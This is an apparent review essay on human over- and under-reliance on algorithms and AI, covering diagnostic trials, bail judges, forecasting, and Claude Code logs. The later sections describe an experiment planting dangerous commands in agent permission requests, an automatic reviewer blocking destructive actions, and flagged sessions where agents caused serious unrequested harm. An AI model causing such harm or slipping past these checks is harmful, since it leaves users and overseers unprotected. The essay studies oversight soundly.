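Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, provide the most direct count of rejected advice. They gave difficult written cases to 97 doctors, three-quarters of them kidney specialists. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three. Doctors in the AI group first answered alone, then saw a suggestion that GPT-5 had already produced, and could change their answer. These doctors wrote no prompts, so bad prompting can't explain their results.

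In 178 cases, a doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right. The doctors corrected 85 of these answers and left 93 wrong. Of the 69 answers that were correct at first, only one became wrong after the doctor saw an incorrect suggestion.

The published percentages imply that this group gave about 272 answers, so the 93 uncorrected errors lowered its accuracy by about 34 percentage points. The doctors with AI scored only 20 points below GPT-5 alone, so they must have regained about 14 points in cases where GPT-5 was wrong, mostly by keeping their own correct answers. Their independence was valuable in those cases, but overall it lost them more points than it gained.

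The rejections were under-reliance by definition, but it is less certain that unwarranted doubt caused them. Doctors who started with more confidence in AI did not benefit significantly more from it. This is evidence against general distrust as the main cause, although the trial was too small to rule it out. Some doctors may not have recognised a rare disease even when they saw its name, and others may have found the suggestion plausible but less likely than their own diagnosis.

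Another part of the loss may have occurred before the doctors saw any advice. The AI group's first answers were right 25% of the time, compared with 37% in the group without AI, although the two groups had similar backgrounds. The difference could be due to chance, or doctors who knew help was coming may have tried less hard at first.

In other trials, wrong advice did more harm. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with diagnoses from GPT-4 in one of three formats. When GPT-4 was right, the radiologists' final diagnosis matched its answer in 75% to 94% of cases, depending on the format and on whether its explanation was also right. When GPT-4 was wrong, their diagnosis still matched its answer in 25% to 80% of cases. They agreed with wrong answers most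 often when GPT-4 listed five possible diagnoses.

These radiologists' much higher rate of accepting correct advice is not directly comparable with the kidney specialists' 48%, because the two studies counted different cases. Spitzer and colleagues counted every case where the radiologist's diagnosis matched the correct advice, including those where the radiologist would have reached the same diagnosis alone. Bentegeac and colleagues counted only cases where the doctor had started with a different answer, which better measures whether advice changed anyone's mind.

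GPT-4 alone still did better than every group of radiologists. Radiologists who saw its step-by-step reasoning rejected its wrong diagnoses about 70% of the time, but many must have chosen other wrong diagnoses instead, or they would have done better than GPT-4.

### Whether newer models have closed the gap

Newer trials more often find that AI helps doctors. *Impact of LLM Assistance on Physician Decision-Making* reports that access to GPT-4o significantly improved the performance of 249 doctors in Indonesia, Kenya and the Netherlands on written cases. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 60 doctors who were already trained in AI. Bentegeac and colleagues report that trial's results as 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without one.

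But AI can help doctors without bringing them up to its own level. With GPT-5, doctors gained 20 points and still scored 20 points below the model. The gap was smallest in the trial by Everett and colleagues, which used an older model and a better procedure. One trial of each kind can't settle the matter, but a newer model alone does not seem to be enough to close the gap. If a model improves and doctors still reject half of its corrections, the gap may even widen.

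Results with real patients are less encouraging. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) describes a trial in 16 Kenyan facilities, where 103 clinical officers treated 9,691 patients with or without help from a language model. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the range of uncertainty included no effect. Failures were rare in both groups, so there was little room for improvement. The failure rate also doesn't show whether the officers rejected good advice, accepted bad advice or seldom needed any.

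Health workers at two Nigerian clinics drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (2026) reports that the workers changed their prescribing for more than half of the patients and were very satisfied with the advice. Doctors at the clinics examined the same patients independently. The workers followed recommendations that agreed with the doctors' decisions only slightly more often than those that did not. Their main difficulty was telling good advice from bad, which more trust in the model would not have solved.

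### Why the stronger partner matters

The trials with doctors fit the pattern in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which combining people and AI led to gains when the people were stronger and losses when the AI was stronger. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed the same data, which cover 370 experimental conditions in 74 studies, on tasks from classifying images to writing code.

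The same behaviour can produce both results. Suppose a person and an agent disagree about 20 cases, and one of them is right each time. The person keeps all her own right answers and accepts half of the agent's right answers, roughly as the kidney specialists did. If she is right in 15 cases, she gets 15 + 2.5 = 17.5 right answers, more than the 15 she would get alone. If the agent is right in 15, she gets 5 + 7.5 = 12.5, fewer than the 15 she would get by always following it.

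The same distrust reduces a professional's accuracy more when the agent is better. Someone who learned to use AI when it was weaker than she was may therefore lose accuracy without becoming any more suspicious. She needs to notice that the agent has improved, but most of these experiments gave participants little chance to notice how good the agent was. Berger and colleagues found that only 10 of the 74 studies told participants the right answers, and results tended to be better in those 10.

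The meta-analysis doesn't show how much of the average loss came from rejecting correct advice, because the average combines cases where the agent was stronger with cases where the person was. When the person is stronger, a loss means that the agent misled her, so distrust can't be the cause.

### Recruiters who stopped paying attention

A better agent made some professionals more prone to the opposite problem, trusting it too much. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* describes a field experiment by Harvard Business School researcher Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, reported in his 2022 working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. He asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 CVs each for a software engineering job. Some worked without AI. The others had an AI system that was correct about 99%, 85% or 75% of the time, and they knew its accuracy in advance.

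Recruiters whose AI was 75% accurate did better than those whose AI was 85% accurate. They spent more time on each application, checked the AI's recommendations and learned where it tended to go wrong. Recruiters with better systems worked faster and were more likely to accept the recommended candidate automatically.

An invented example shows how a worse system can lead to better decisions. Suppose one recruiter has a system that gets 85 of 100 CVs right, and she barely looks at them. She corrects two of its errors and changes one correct answer to a wrong one, so she gets 86 right. Another recruiter has a system that gets 75 right, and she reads every CV closely. She corrects 15 of its 25 errors and changes two correct answers to wrong ones, so she gets 88 right. The first recruiter would have beaten both results if she had read closely with the better system. Dell'Acqua does not recommend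 that firms buy worse AI.

The recruiters faced a different decision from the radiologists, who gave a good AI too little weight, so the two results may not conflict. A recruiter decides how carefully to read a CV and can save time by accepting the AI's choice. The radiologists had to estimate probabilities for every patient, and they spent about 4% longer on each one when they had the AI's prediction. They had difficulty afterwards, when combining that prediction with what they had seen themselves.

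The same person can rely on an agent too much in one decision and too little in another. A recruiter might skim most of the CVs because she trusts the agent, then disagree with it about one candidate and choose her own hurried impression over a recommendation that was right. Telling her to trust the agent more could improve how she settles disagreements, but it could also lead her to read the CVs even less closely.

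The more careful recruiters benefited from doubt that was warranted, because they knew that their system was wrong about a quarter of the time. With the 99% accurate system, even perfect checking could correct only about one CV in 100, so close reading would be worth the time only if a mistake had very serious consequences.

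## Records of people overruling algorithms at work

Employers and courts keep records of decisions in which people overrule an algorithm in their ordinary work. These decisions can affect who gets a job, who goes to jail or whether stock runs out. Researchers have used the records to find out whether overruling the algorithm led to better results. Most of the algorithms in these records are simple scoring systems or forecasting models.

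### What the records leave out

A court learns whether a defendant will misbehave before trial only if a judge releases him. Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 100 defendants, a judge jails 20 of them, and 8 of the other 80 miss a court date or commit a new crime. If 10 of the 20 in jail would have done the same, the judge prevented 10 of the 18 cases of misconduct that would have followed from taking the algorithm's advice. If only one would have, she jailed 19 people who would not have misbehaved. The court's records are the same in both cases. Employers have a similar difficulty because they never see how a rejected applicant would have worked.

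The person may also have information the algorithm lacks. A manager who interviews a low-scoring applicant might learn that he did the same job well elsewhere. In the data, hiring him looks like ignoring the score for no reason. Researchers therefore have to judge an override by its results, and can't call it a mistake just because it contradicts the algorithm.

### Managers who hired against a test

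In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that recruited for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants answered an online questionnaire about their skills, their personality and how they would handle situations at work, and an algorithm rated them green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they liked. The study measured success mainly by how long workers stayed. Half of those who left did so within 99 days, after the firm had paid for weeks of training.

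The test was useful. Firms introduced it at different locations at different times, and workers hired with its help stayed about 25% longer than those hired without it.

Hoffman and colleagues counted one exception for each pair in which a manager hired one applicant and passed over a better-rated one from the same pool. They divided the total by the largest number possible. Suppose six greens and four lower-rated yellows apply for three jobs. A manager who hires two greens and one yellow has passed over four greens for that yellow, which makes four exceptions. Hiring three yellows would have made 18, so her exception rate is 22%, which was also the average across nearly 3,700 applicant pools.

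Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. At the same location, workers hired by a manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher stayed in the job for about 6% less time, even when the managers had similar applicants to choose from. If managers had overruled the test only when they knew better, more exceptions should have led to better hires.

The researchers could observe outcomes for some of the applicants whom managers had passed over, because managers sometimes hired them later. Greens passed over for a red stayed about 14% longer than the red, and yellows passed over for a red stayed about 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed 4% longer, a difference that could be due to chance.

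The records didn't include job offers, so a manager would seem to have ignored the test if her green applicants had all turned her down. But the result was similar in pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this was less likely to happen. Managers also don't seem to have been choosing faster workers who happened to leave early. In the six firms that recorded output per hour, managers who made more exceptions did not get more productive workers.

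The study can't show how many exceptions came from doubt about the test. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers were often biased or mistaken, but a manager who hires a yellow applicant because they share a hobby may fully accept that a green applicant would have stayed longer. The managers also rarely supervised the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues caution that a manager's impressions may be more useful in skilled jobs or where people work in teams.

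### Judges who overruled bail recommendations

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023; journal version 2025) examined 37,855 bail cases heard by 62 judges in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored defendants on factors such as age, past convictions and pending charges, and recommended release or detention. Judges overruled it in 18% of cases. They jailed 12% of the defendants recommended for release and released 54% of those recommended for detention.

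The law required these judges to release most defendants and to consider only the risk that someone would miss court or commit a new crime, so their success is easier to measure than success in most jobs. A judge may still overrule the algorithm because she is more lenient, even if she agrees about who is risky. To separate leniency from disagreement about risk, Angelova and colleagues compared judges with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

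This comparison requires outcomes for defendants the judge jailed but the algorithm would have released. The court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the judges saw similar defendants. For defendants below a given score, the researchers plotted the share each judge released against the misconduct rate among those released. Some judges released nearly all of these defendants, so the researchers could extend the trend to a release rate of 100% and estimate the misconduct rate if everyone below that score were released. Without using the random assignment, they could have concluded that anywhere from none to 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, depending on what they assumed about the jailed defendants.

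With this method, they estimated that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm (95% confidence interval roughly 78% to 100%). On average, judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% of judges did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release, although the true share could be nearer 40%.

Among the defendants whom judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct. If judges had released everyone, an estimated 14.7% would have done so, which would mean that the jailed defendants were less risky on average than those released. The difference is within the margin of error, but it gives little sign that judges were jailing the riskier defendants.

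When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The weighting matters because a judge might reasonably tolerate more missed court dates to prevent more violence.

### What the better judges did differently

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. The estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify these judges with confidence, so Angelova and colleagues compared the judges most likely to have beaten it with the rest. The stronger group's misconduct rate was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than the algorithm's, while the weaker group's was 3.5 points higher. A judge's results in the first half of her cases predicted her results in the second half, so the differences were not just luck.

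Both groups overruled the algorithm about equally often and for similar defendants, so the arithmetic limit on override rates would not have distinguished them. They also had similar years of experience and political affiliations. The only background factor that clearly mattered was police work. Former officers were less likely to be in the stronger group.

The stronger and weaker judges differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. Judges received a report on each defendant and usually decided before the hearing. The weaker judges released fewer defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They released more defendants whose reports noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a witness, although these factors did predict misconduct. They also required money bail more often, while the stronger judges more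 often required supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems.

Weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant in front of them. After they heard the case of someone accused of committing a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. The stronger judges' release rate hardly changed.

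Private information is a good reason to override an algorithm only if the person can tell which information matters. Angelova and colleagues estimate that the weaker judges would have done better if they had applied their usual habits to the algorithm's data alone, while the stronger judges did better with the extra information. Making everyone follow the algorithm would prevent the weaker judges' mistakes but also waste the stronger judges' skill.

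### Overrides that come from fear of blame

A judge may overrule an algorithm she believes is accurate because she fears a scandal if someone she releases commits a violent crime. Nobody will find out if someone she jails would have been harmless. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before an election, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little. The judges' opinion of the algorithm probably did not change with the election.

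Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, reports evidence that a recommendation can also protect a judge from blame. Kentucky judges already had predictions of each defendant's risk when a 2011 policy added a recommendation not to require money bail from people at low or moderate risk. For defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk, the recommendation raised the share who avoided money bail by 30% to 40%.

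The policy also required judges to consider the predictions, which some may have ignored before. Albright estimates that judges had already used them in about 80% of cases, and adjusts the result for this. Better information therefore doesn't explain most of the change. Albright suggests that judges felt safer being lenient when they could share the blame for a bad outcome with whoever designed the recommendation. If so, judges will keep overriding some recommendations no matter how much evidence they receive about the algorithm's accuracy.

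### Small corrections to forecasts

Companies that supply goods often use software to forecast demand, and their planners then adjust the forecasts by hand. The adjustments are supposed to allow for unusual events, such as a promotion. These records are better suited to studying micromanagement than those from courts or hiring, because the system has already done the work and the planner is correcting it item by item. The company also sees its sales whether or not anyone changed the forecast, so researchers can score both the original and the adjusted version. (Sales can still understate demand if a product runs out.)

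*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) analysed more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. In three of the companies, planners' adjustments improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while smaller ones often made the forecasts worse.

The difference is partly arithmetic, because an adjustment can never reduce an error by more than its own size. If the software forecasts sales of 1,000 units and a planner raises this to 1,020, she can improve the forecast by at most 20 units. If the company then sells 980, she has doubled the error from 20 to 40. Suppose instead that she raises the forecast to 1,600 because she knows a supermarket is about to promote the product. If the company sells 1,500, she has reduced the error from 500 to 100. A large adjustment can also do more damage, but a planner is more likely to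 have a specific reason for making one.

When an adjustment is much smaller than the typical error, its value depends almost entirely on whether it goes in the right direction. If small adjustments reduce accuracy on average, planners can't usefully predict whether the software's forecast is too high or too low. A planner with private information about a product would usually have grounds for a bigger change.

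Planners' upward adjustments to forecasts were much less likely to improve accuracy than their downward ones, and more often went in the wrong direction. Fildes and colleagues attribute this to optimism. A planner who hopes a product will sell well may have no particular doubt about the software, so more evidence of its accuracy might not stop her from raising the forecast. Fildes and colleagues also developed statistical models to correct the biases in planners' adjustments while keeping some of the benefit of what planners know.

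Even a harmless adjustment to a forecast takes time. At two minutes each, 10,000 small adjustments would take more than 330 hours, or about two months of one person's work. In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) found that the four companies they studied made too many adjustments, and asked forecasters to consider whether accuracy would suffer if they made half as many and spent the time chatting with colleagues.

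This is the clearest record of micromanagement in the field, because it shows people repeatedly correcting a system's work with little or no gain in quality. Planners would do better to adjust forecasts only when they know about something the software can't have taken into account.

### When merchants' overrides paid off

An experiment can test the power to override more directly, because the employer decides where people have it. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports one at a car parts retailer whose merchants could overrule a data-driven tool. The researchers looked at the effect on profits, which includes the value of any information the merchants had and the tool lacked.

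The merchants' overrides reduced profits overall. They raised profits on products whose sales were still growing, but lowered them on mature and declining products. One likely reason is that a tool based on past sales has little data on new products. For example, few people will have bought replacement brakes for a recent car model, but a merchant may know that thousands of these cars will soon need them. For a part that has sold steadily for ten years, the sales record already contains most of what the merchant knows.

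The average loss from overrides is therefore a poor reason to abolish them. A firm could instead let merchants decide about new products and make it harder for them to overrule the tool on old ones.

People may also need the power to stop rare but obvious errors. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca) describes pricing algorithms that tracked competitors' prices and eventually listed a textbook at 23 million dollars. In another case, software priced thousands of products at a penny, which cost many small vendors up to £100,000. Almost anyone would have recognised these prices as wrong, but a person doesn't need to review every ordinary price to catch them. The system could require approval only when a price is far outside its usual range.

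### The dispute over biased risk scores

Doubts about risk scores in courts are often more about racial bias than overall accuracy. *Judging Risk*, a law review article, notes that a growing number of critics question whether the scores are valid and whether they reinforce bias. It argues that this debate has neglected how judges use the scores in practice.

Critics object partly to the data, because courts record arrests and many crimes never lead to one. One critic told Government Technology, a news outlet, that if police arrest Black Americans far more often than white Americans for similar crimes, this will affect the scores. Suppose that in each of two groups, 20 of every 100 people reoffend, but police arrest 10 of those 20 in the first group and 5 in the second. A score based on arrests will rate the first group as twice as risky, and it will look accurate if researchers test it against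 new arrests.

Critics also object that scores wrongly label Black defendants as dangerous more often than white defendants. Defenders can reply that a given score corresponds to the same risk for both groups. Both can be right, as an invented example with 100 people in each group shows:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Of these, reoffend | 25 (50%) | 10 (50%) |
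| Rated low risk | 50 | 80 |
| Of these, reoffend | 5 (10%) | 8 (10%) |
| People who don't reoffend | 70 | 82 |
| Of these, rated high risk | 25 (36%) | 10 (12%) |

A high rating means a 50% risk of reoffending in both groups, but people in group A who would not reoffend are three times as likely to receive one as those in group B. If two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score whose ratings mean the same risk in both can't also have the same false positive and false negative rates in both. Better data can't remove this conflict unless it makes the score perfect or shows that the groups' true rates are the same, so people have to decide which kind of fairness matters more.

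A biased score may still be fairer than the judge who would otherwise decide. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, compared bail judges with an algorithm the researchers had built. No one can observe whether a jailed defendant would have missed court, so they used the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. They started with defendants whom lenient judges had released and let the algorithm choose which of them to jail, until it had jailed as large a share as stricter judges did. They could then use court records to compare how often released defendants missed court.

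In a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, an algorithm reduced missed court appearances by about a quarter without jailing more people, or reduced the number in jail by about 42% without increasing missed appearances. It could also reduce racial disparities at the same time. Judges had information the algorithm lacked, but they seemed to treat noise as useful information. The simulation shows the potential benefit of the algorithm's choices, and judges who could overrule it would achieve less if they rejected its good recommendations.

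Judges' discretion can also reduce racial disparity. Angelova and colleagues compared release rates for white and non-white defendants with the same underlying risk of misconduct, and found that about a third of the judges had a smaller racial gap than the algorithm would have had. More accurate judges also tended to be fairer, so the less accurate ones were not simply giving up accuracy for racial fairness. In a survey, the less accurate judges placed far more importance on demographic factors such as race.

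Angelova and colleagues count both missed court dates and new arrests as misconduct. If police watch Black defendants more closely, a judge who releases them against the algorithm's advice will seem to have made more mistakes than she did. Missed court dates, the main outcome for Kleinberg and colleagues, depend less on policing. When Angelova and colleagues counted only missed court dates, most judges still did worse than the algorithm. This supports their finding about accuracy but doesn't settle whether the algorithm is fair.

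An early draft of Albright's study reported that a uniform recommendation to Kentucky judges raised the share of defendants who avoided money bail by 17.5 percentage points among white defendants and 9.4 points among Black defendants. Black defendants were 9.3 points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail. If judges had always followed the recommendation, the gap would have been 3.3 points, reflecting the larger share of Black defendants with high risk scores.

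Most of the uneven effect came from differences between judges. Those who saw more Black defendants followed the lenient recommendation less often, and Albright found little sign in the draft that the same judge responded differently to Black and white defendants. Albright left this result out of the abstract and introduction of the 2025 version, so it deserves less weight than the main finding. It still illustrates how judges' overrides can widen a racial gap produced by a score. A judge may be right to suspect a score of bias, but overruling it makes her decisions fairer only if her overrides are less biased than the score.

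## Records of AI agents in everyday use

Judges, managers and planners overruled algorithms that produced a score or a forecast and left the action to a person. AI agents act for their users, and their logs record which commands the agent ran, whether a person approved each one, and whether anyone stopped the agent partway. The logs seldom show whether the agent would have done as well with less supervision, so they are better evidence of how closely people supervise agents than of whether that supervision is excessive.

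Most of these records come from programming. Programmers can run code to see if it works, so they may learn to trust an agent sooner than lawyers or doctors, who often need as much expertise to check an answer as to produce one.

### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people use Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. Anthropic makes both the agent and the Claude models behind it. Users can approve the agent's actions one at a time or have them all approved automatically. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions chose full automatic approval about 20% of the time, while those with 750 sessions chose it over 40% of the time.

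Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with about 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. Anthropic counts a turn as running from when the agent starts working until it stops. It explains the difference by noting that people who approve every action in advance have little need to interrupt, whereas those who let the agent run must step in when it goes wrong. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks that need more human input.

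Most of the common reasons users interrupt agents don't suggest general distrust. Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical information or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some corrections must have come from doubts about the agent's work, but supplying a fact the agent could not have known is not micromanagement.

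The product's default settings could explain the rise in automatic approval even if users' trust did not grow. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the agent originally asked for approval before every file change or command. If 40% of users wanted automatic approval from their first day, but half of them took months to change the setting, the share using it would rise from 20% to 40% without anyone's trust changing.

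The comparison is also partly between different people. It covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it the following February, so anyone who reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent probably stopped using it long before their 750th session.

Anthropic also examined agents that other companies had built on its models, and found less human involvement in complex tasks than in simple ones. A person was involved in some way in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex. One likely reason is that approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

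### The claim that agents have too little freedom

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. If so, people are under-delegating on a large scale.

In early October 2025, one turn in 1,000 lasted more than about 25 minutes. By January 2026, one in 1,000 lasted more than 45 minutes. The increase was smooth, with no jump when Anthropic released new models, which suggests that the existing models could already have worked for longer. But users may also have brought larger tasks, and the product improved. The typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January.

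Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. People can therefore intervene less and still get better results. Intervening less may not have caused the improvement, though, because Anthropic released two stronger models during those months, and a stronger model would both succeed more often and need less help.

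Anthropic also compares the longest turns with an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, only one turn in 1,000 lasted longer than about 42 minutes.

This gap is much less informative than it looks, because METR's figure measures how long the task would take a person, not how long the agent runs. If an agent finishes five hours of human work in 30 minutes without interruption, the log will show a 30-minute turn, even though the agent had all the freedom it could use. With a 50% success rate, a user may also sensibly check a five-hour job partway through.

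Anthropic acknowledges that the two measures are not directly comparable, but argues that together they suggest agents have less latitude than they can handle. That may well be true. A direct test would randomly assign similar tasks to closer or looser supervision, then compare the quality of the work and the time people spent on it. No one has yet done this, and Anthropic has an interest in the conclusion because it sells the agent and benefits when people use it more.

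### What approving every step achieves

Better evidence exists about one form of supervision, approving an agent's actions one by one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission but rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval.

A 97% approval rate is consistent with careful review. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of commands. People may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach or have thought of something they forgot to mention. The contrast suggests that people think harder about plans than about single commands, but it doesn't show that they rejected the right plans.

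Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to find out whether people notice a dangerous request. The testers worked on code in a test environment, and in each session the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which had no effect if approved. 13.6% of the testers rejected it. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests.

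Anthropic gave the same commands to its automatic reviewer, called auto mode. This is a separate program that checks each action and tries to block those that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. It blocked 89% of the commands. The published counts also show how often the testers and the program agreed:

| | Tester rejected | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
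| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

Adding the tester's judgement to the automatic check would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

If people outside the experiment behave the same way, approving every step takes a lot of time and provides little protection. Suppose an agent asks for permission 200 times a day and the user spends ten seconds on each request, for a total of 33 minutes. If one of the 200 commands is dangerous, a user who does as well as the average tester will approve it 86% of the time. In terms of the inequality for when a check is worthwhile, the reviewer catches a small share of the errors but spends time on every check.

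A user could instead review only irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. In its February study, Anthropic estimated that these made up only 0.8% of agents' actions. The user would still need other safeguards, because an action that can be undone may do harm before anyone notices.

By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. These users may still examine the finished code. In a survey of 203 developers reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved some kinds of action without a close look.

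The testers' result may not fully apply to real work. They had no code of their own to protect, and a programmer connected to her employer's database might read requests more carefully. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which probably favored the automatic check. A person might be better at spotting an action that is normally harmless but wrong for her project. The experiment measured how many dangerous commands auto mode blocked, but not how many harmless ones it would have blocked.

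Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison depends on which sessions the system flags. For example, two equally safe modes could each have 10 seriously harmful sessions out of 10,000. If the system flagged all 10 in each mode, but flagged 160 manual sessions in total and 420 in auto mode, the rates among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%.

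Users at business customers that adopted auto mode produced about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code). These customers chose to adopt it, so they may already have been more productive or had work that suited it better. The number of pull requests also does not measure how useful the changes were.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. On 22 October, it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps, to take effect the following week. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The new default makes later logs harder to interpret, because someone who leaves auto mode on may trust the agent no more than someone who kept the old setting.

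Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, agree that having a person approve actions does not ensure reliable oversight, but they would change the conditions of review. They want developers to make users pause at important points and help them follow what the agent is doing. They also want employers to rotate reviewers and train them to recognise fatigue. Anthropic tested only ordinary permission requests, so its experiment does not show whether people would catch more with this kind of support.

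### Why more checking can still miss the error

People may check a lot and still miss an error because they make the wrong checks. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied this in a laboratory, where they knew what errors the agent had made. They gave each of 36 people six short programming tasks and an agent that wrote the code. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had an error that a compulsory automatic test revealed, and in the remaining two it had an error that the test missed. The researchers had told participants that the test covered only basic functions.

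The researchers recorded the outcome of 71 tasks with a hidden error. Participants fixed the error in 28 and missed it or failed to fix it in the other 43. Yet in 65 of the 71, they had made at least one check beyond the compulsory test.

One task was to work out how much a customer owed. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work might not expose this error. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see it immediately, because the balance should be zero. In 23 of the 71 tasks, people made only general checks. In 35, they produced evidence that revealed the error, but in five of these they did not realise what it meant.

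Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had succeeded. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They also spent less time on these tasks, averaging 5.8 minutes, compared with 10.8 minutes when they found the error.

After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had worked. They made extra checks about as often in the second half as in the first, but the share of hidden errors they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. More of their later checks tested a specific requirement, and they were better at recognising errors in the results. Some of the improvement may have come from practice.

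Seeing a visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, though perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors when the task came straight after one with a visible error, and one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This is weak evidence, because the second group had only six people. But it suggests that seeing an agent fail can be useful, whereas in the forecasting experiments it led people to reject a model that forecast better than they did.

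The number of checks is therefore a poor measure of how well someone supervises an agent, since a user can micromanage an agent and still let a serious error through. The study doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary work, because the researchers planted a hidden error in a third of the tasks. The errors also varied in difficulty. Participants fixed 75% of those in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest.

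### Human review when AI writes most of the code

In larger organisations, a colleague usually reviews a pull request before it is added to the shared code. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 at a software company that had set out to double its developers' output with AI. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. People reviewed AI-written code less closely as the amount of it grew, whereas too much distrust of agents might have led them to keep reviewing it closely.

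| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by half. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. So reviewers did as much detailed reviewing as they had earlier, but it covered a smaller share of the code.

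He, Agarwal and colleagues compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written ones were just as likely to receive a human review, but they drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to acceptance. Reviewers may have had more doubts about AI-written code, but the changes may also have been more complex in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

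The reduction in human review did no obvious immediate harm. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and authors were not disproportionately likely to fix bugs soon after an AI-written change. The earlier level of review may have been higher than necessary, or the damage may not have appeared yet, since these measures miss many defects and don't show whether the code will be hard to maintain. The company was unusually enthusiastic about AI, so others may have kept more of their human review.

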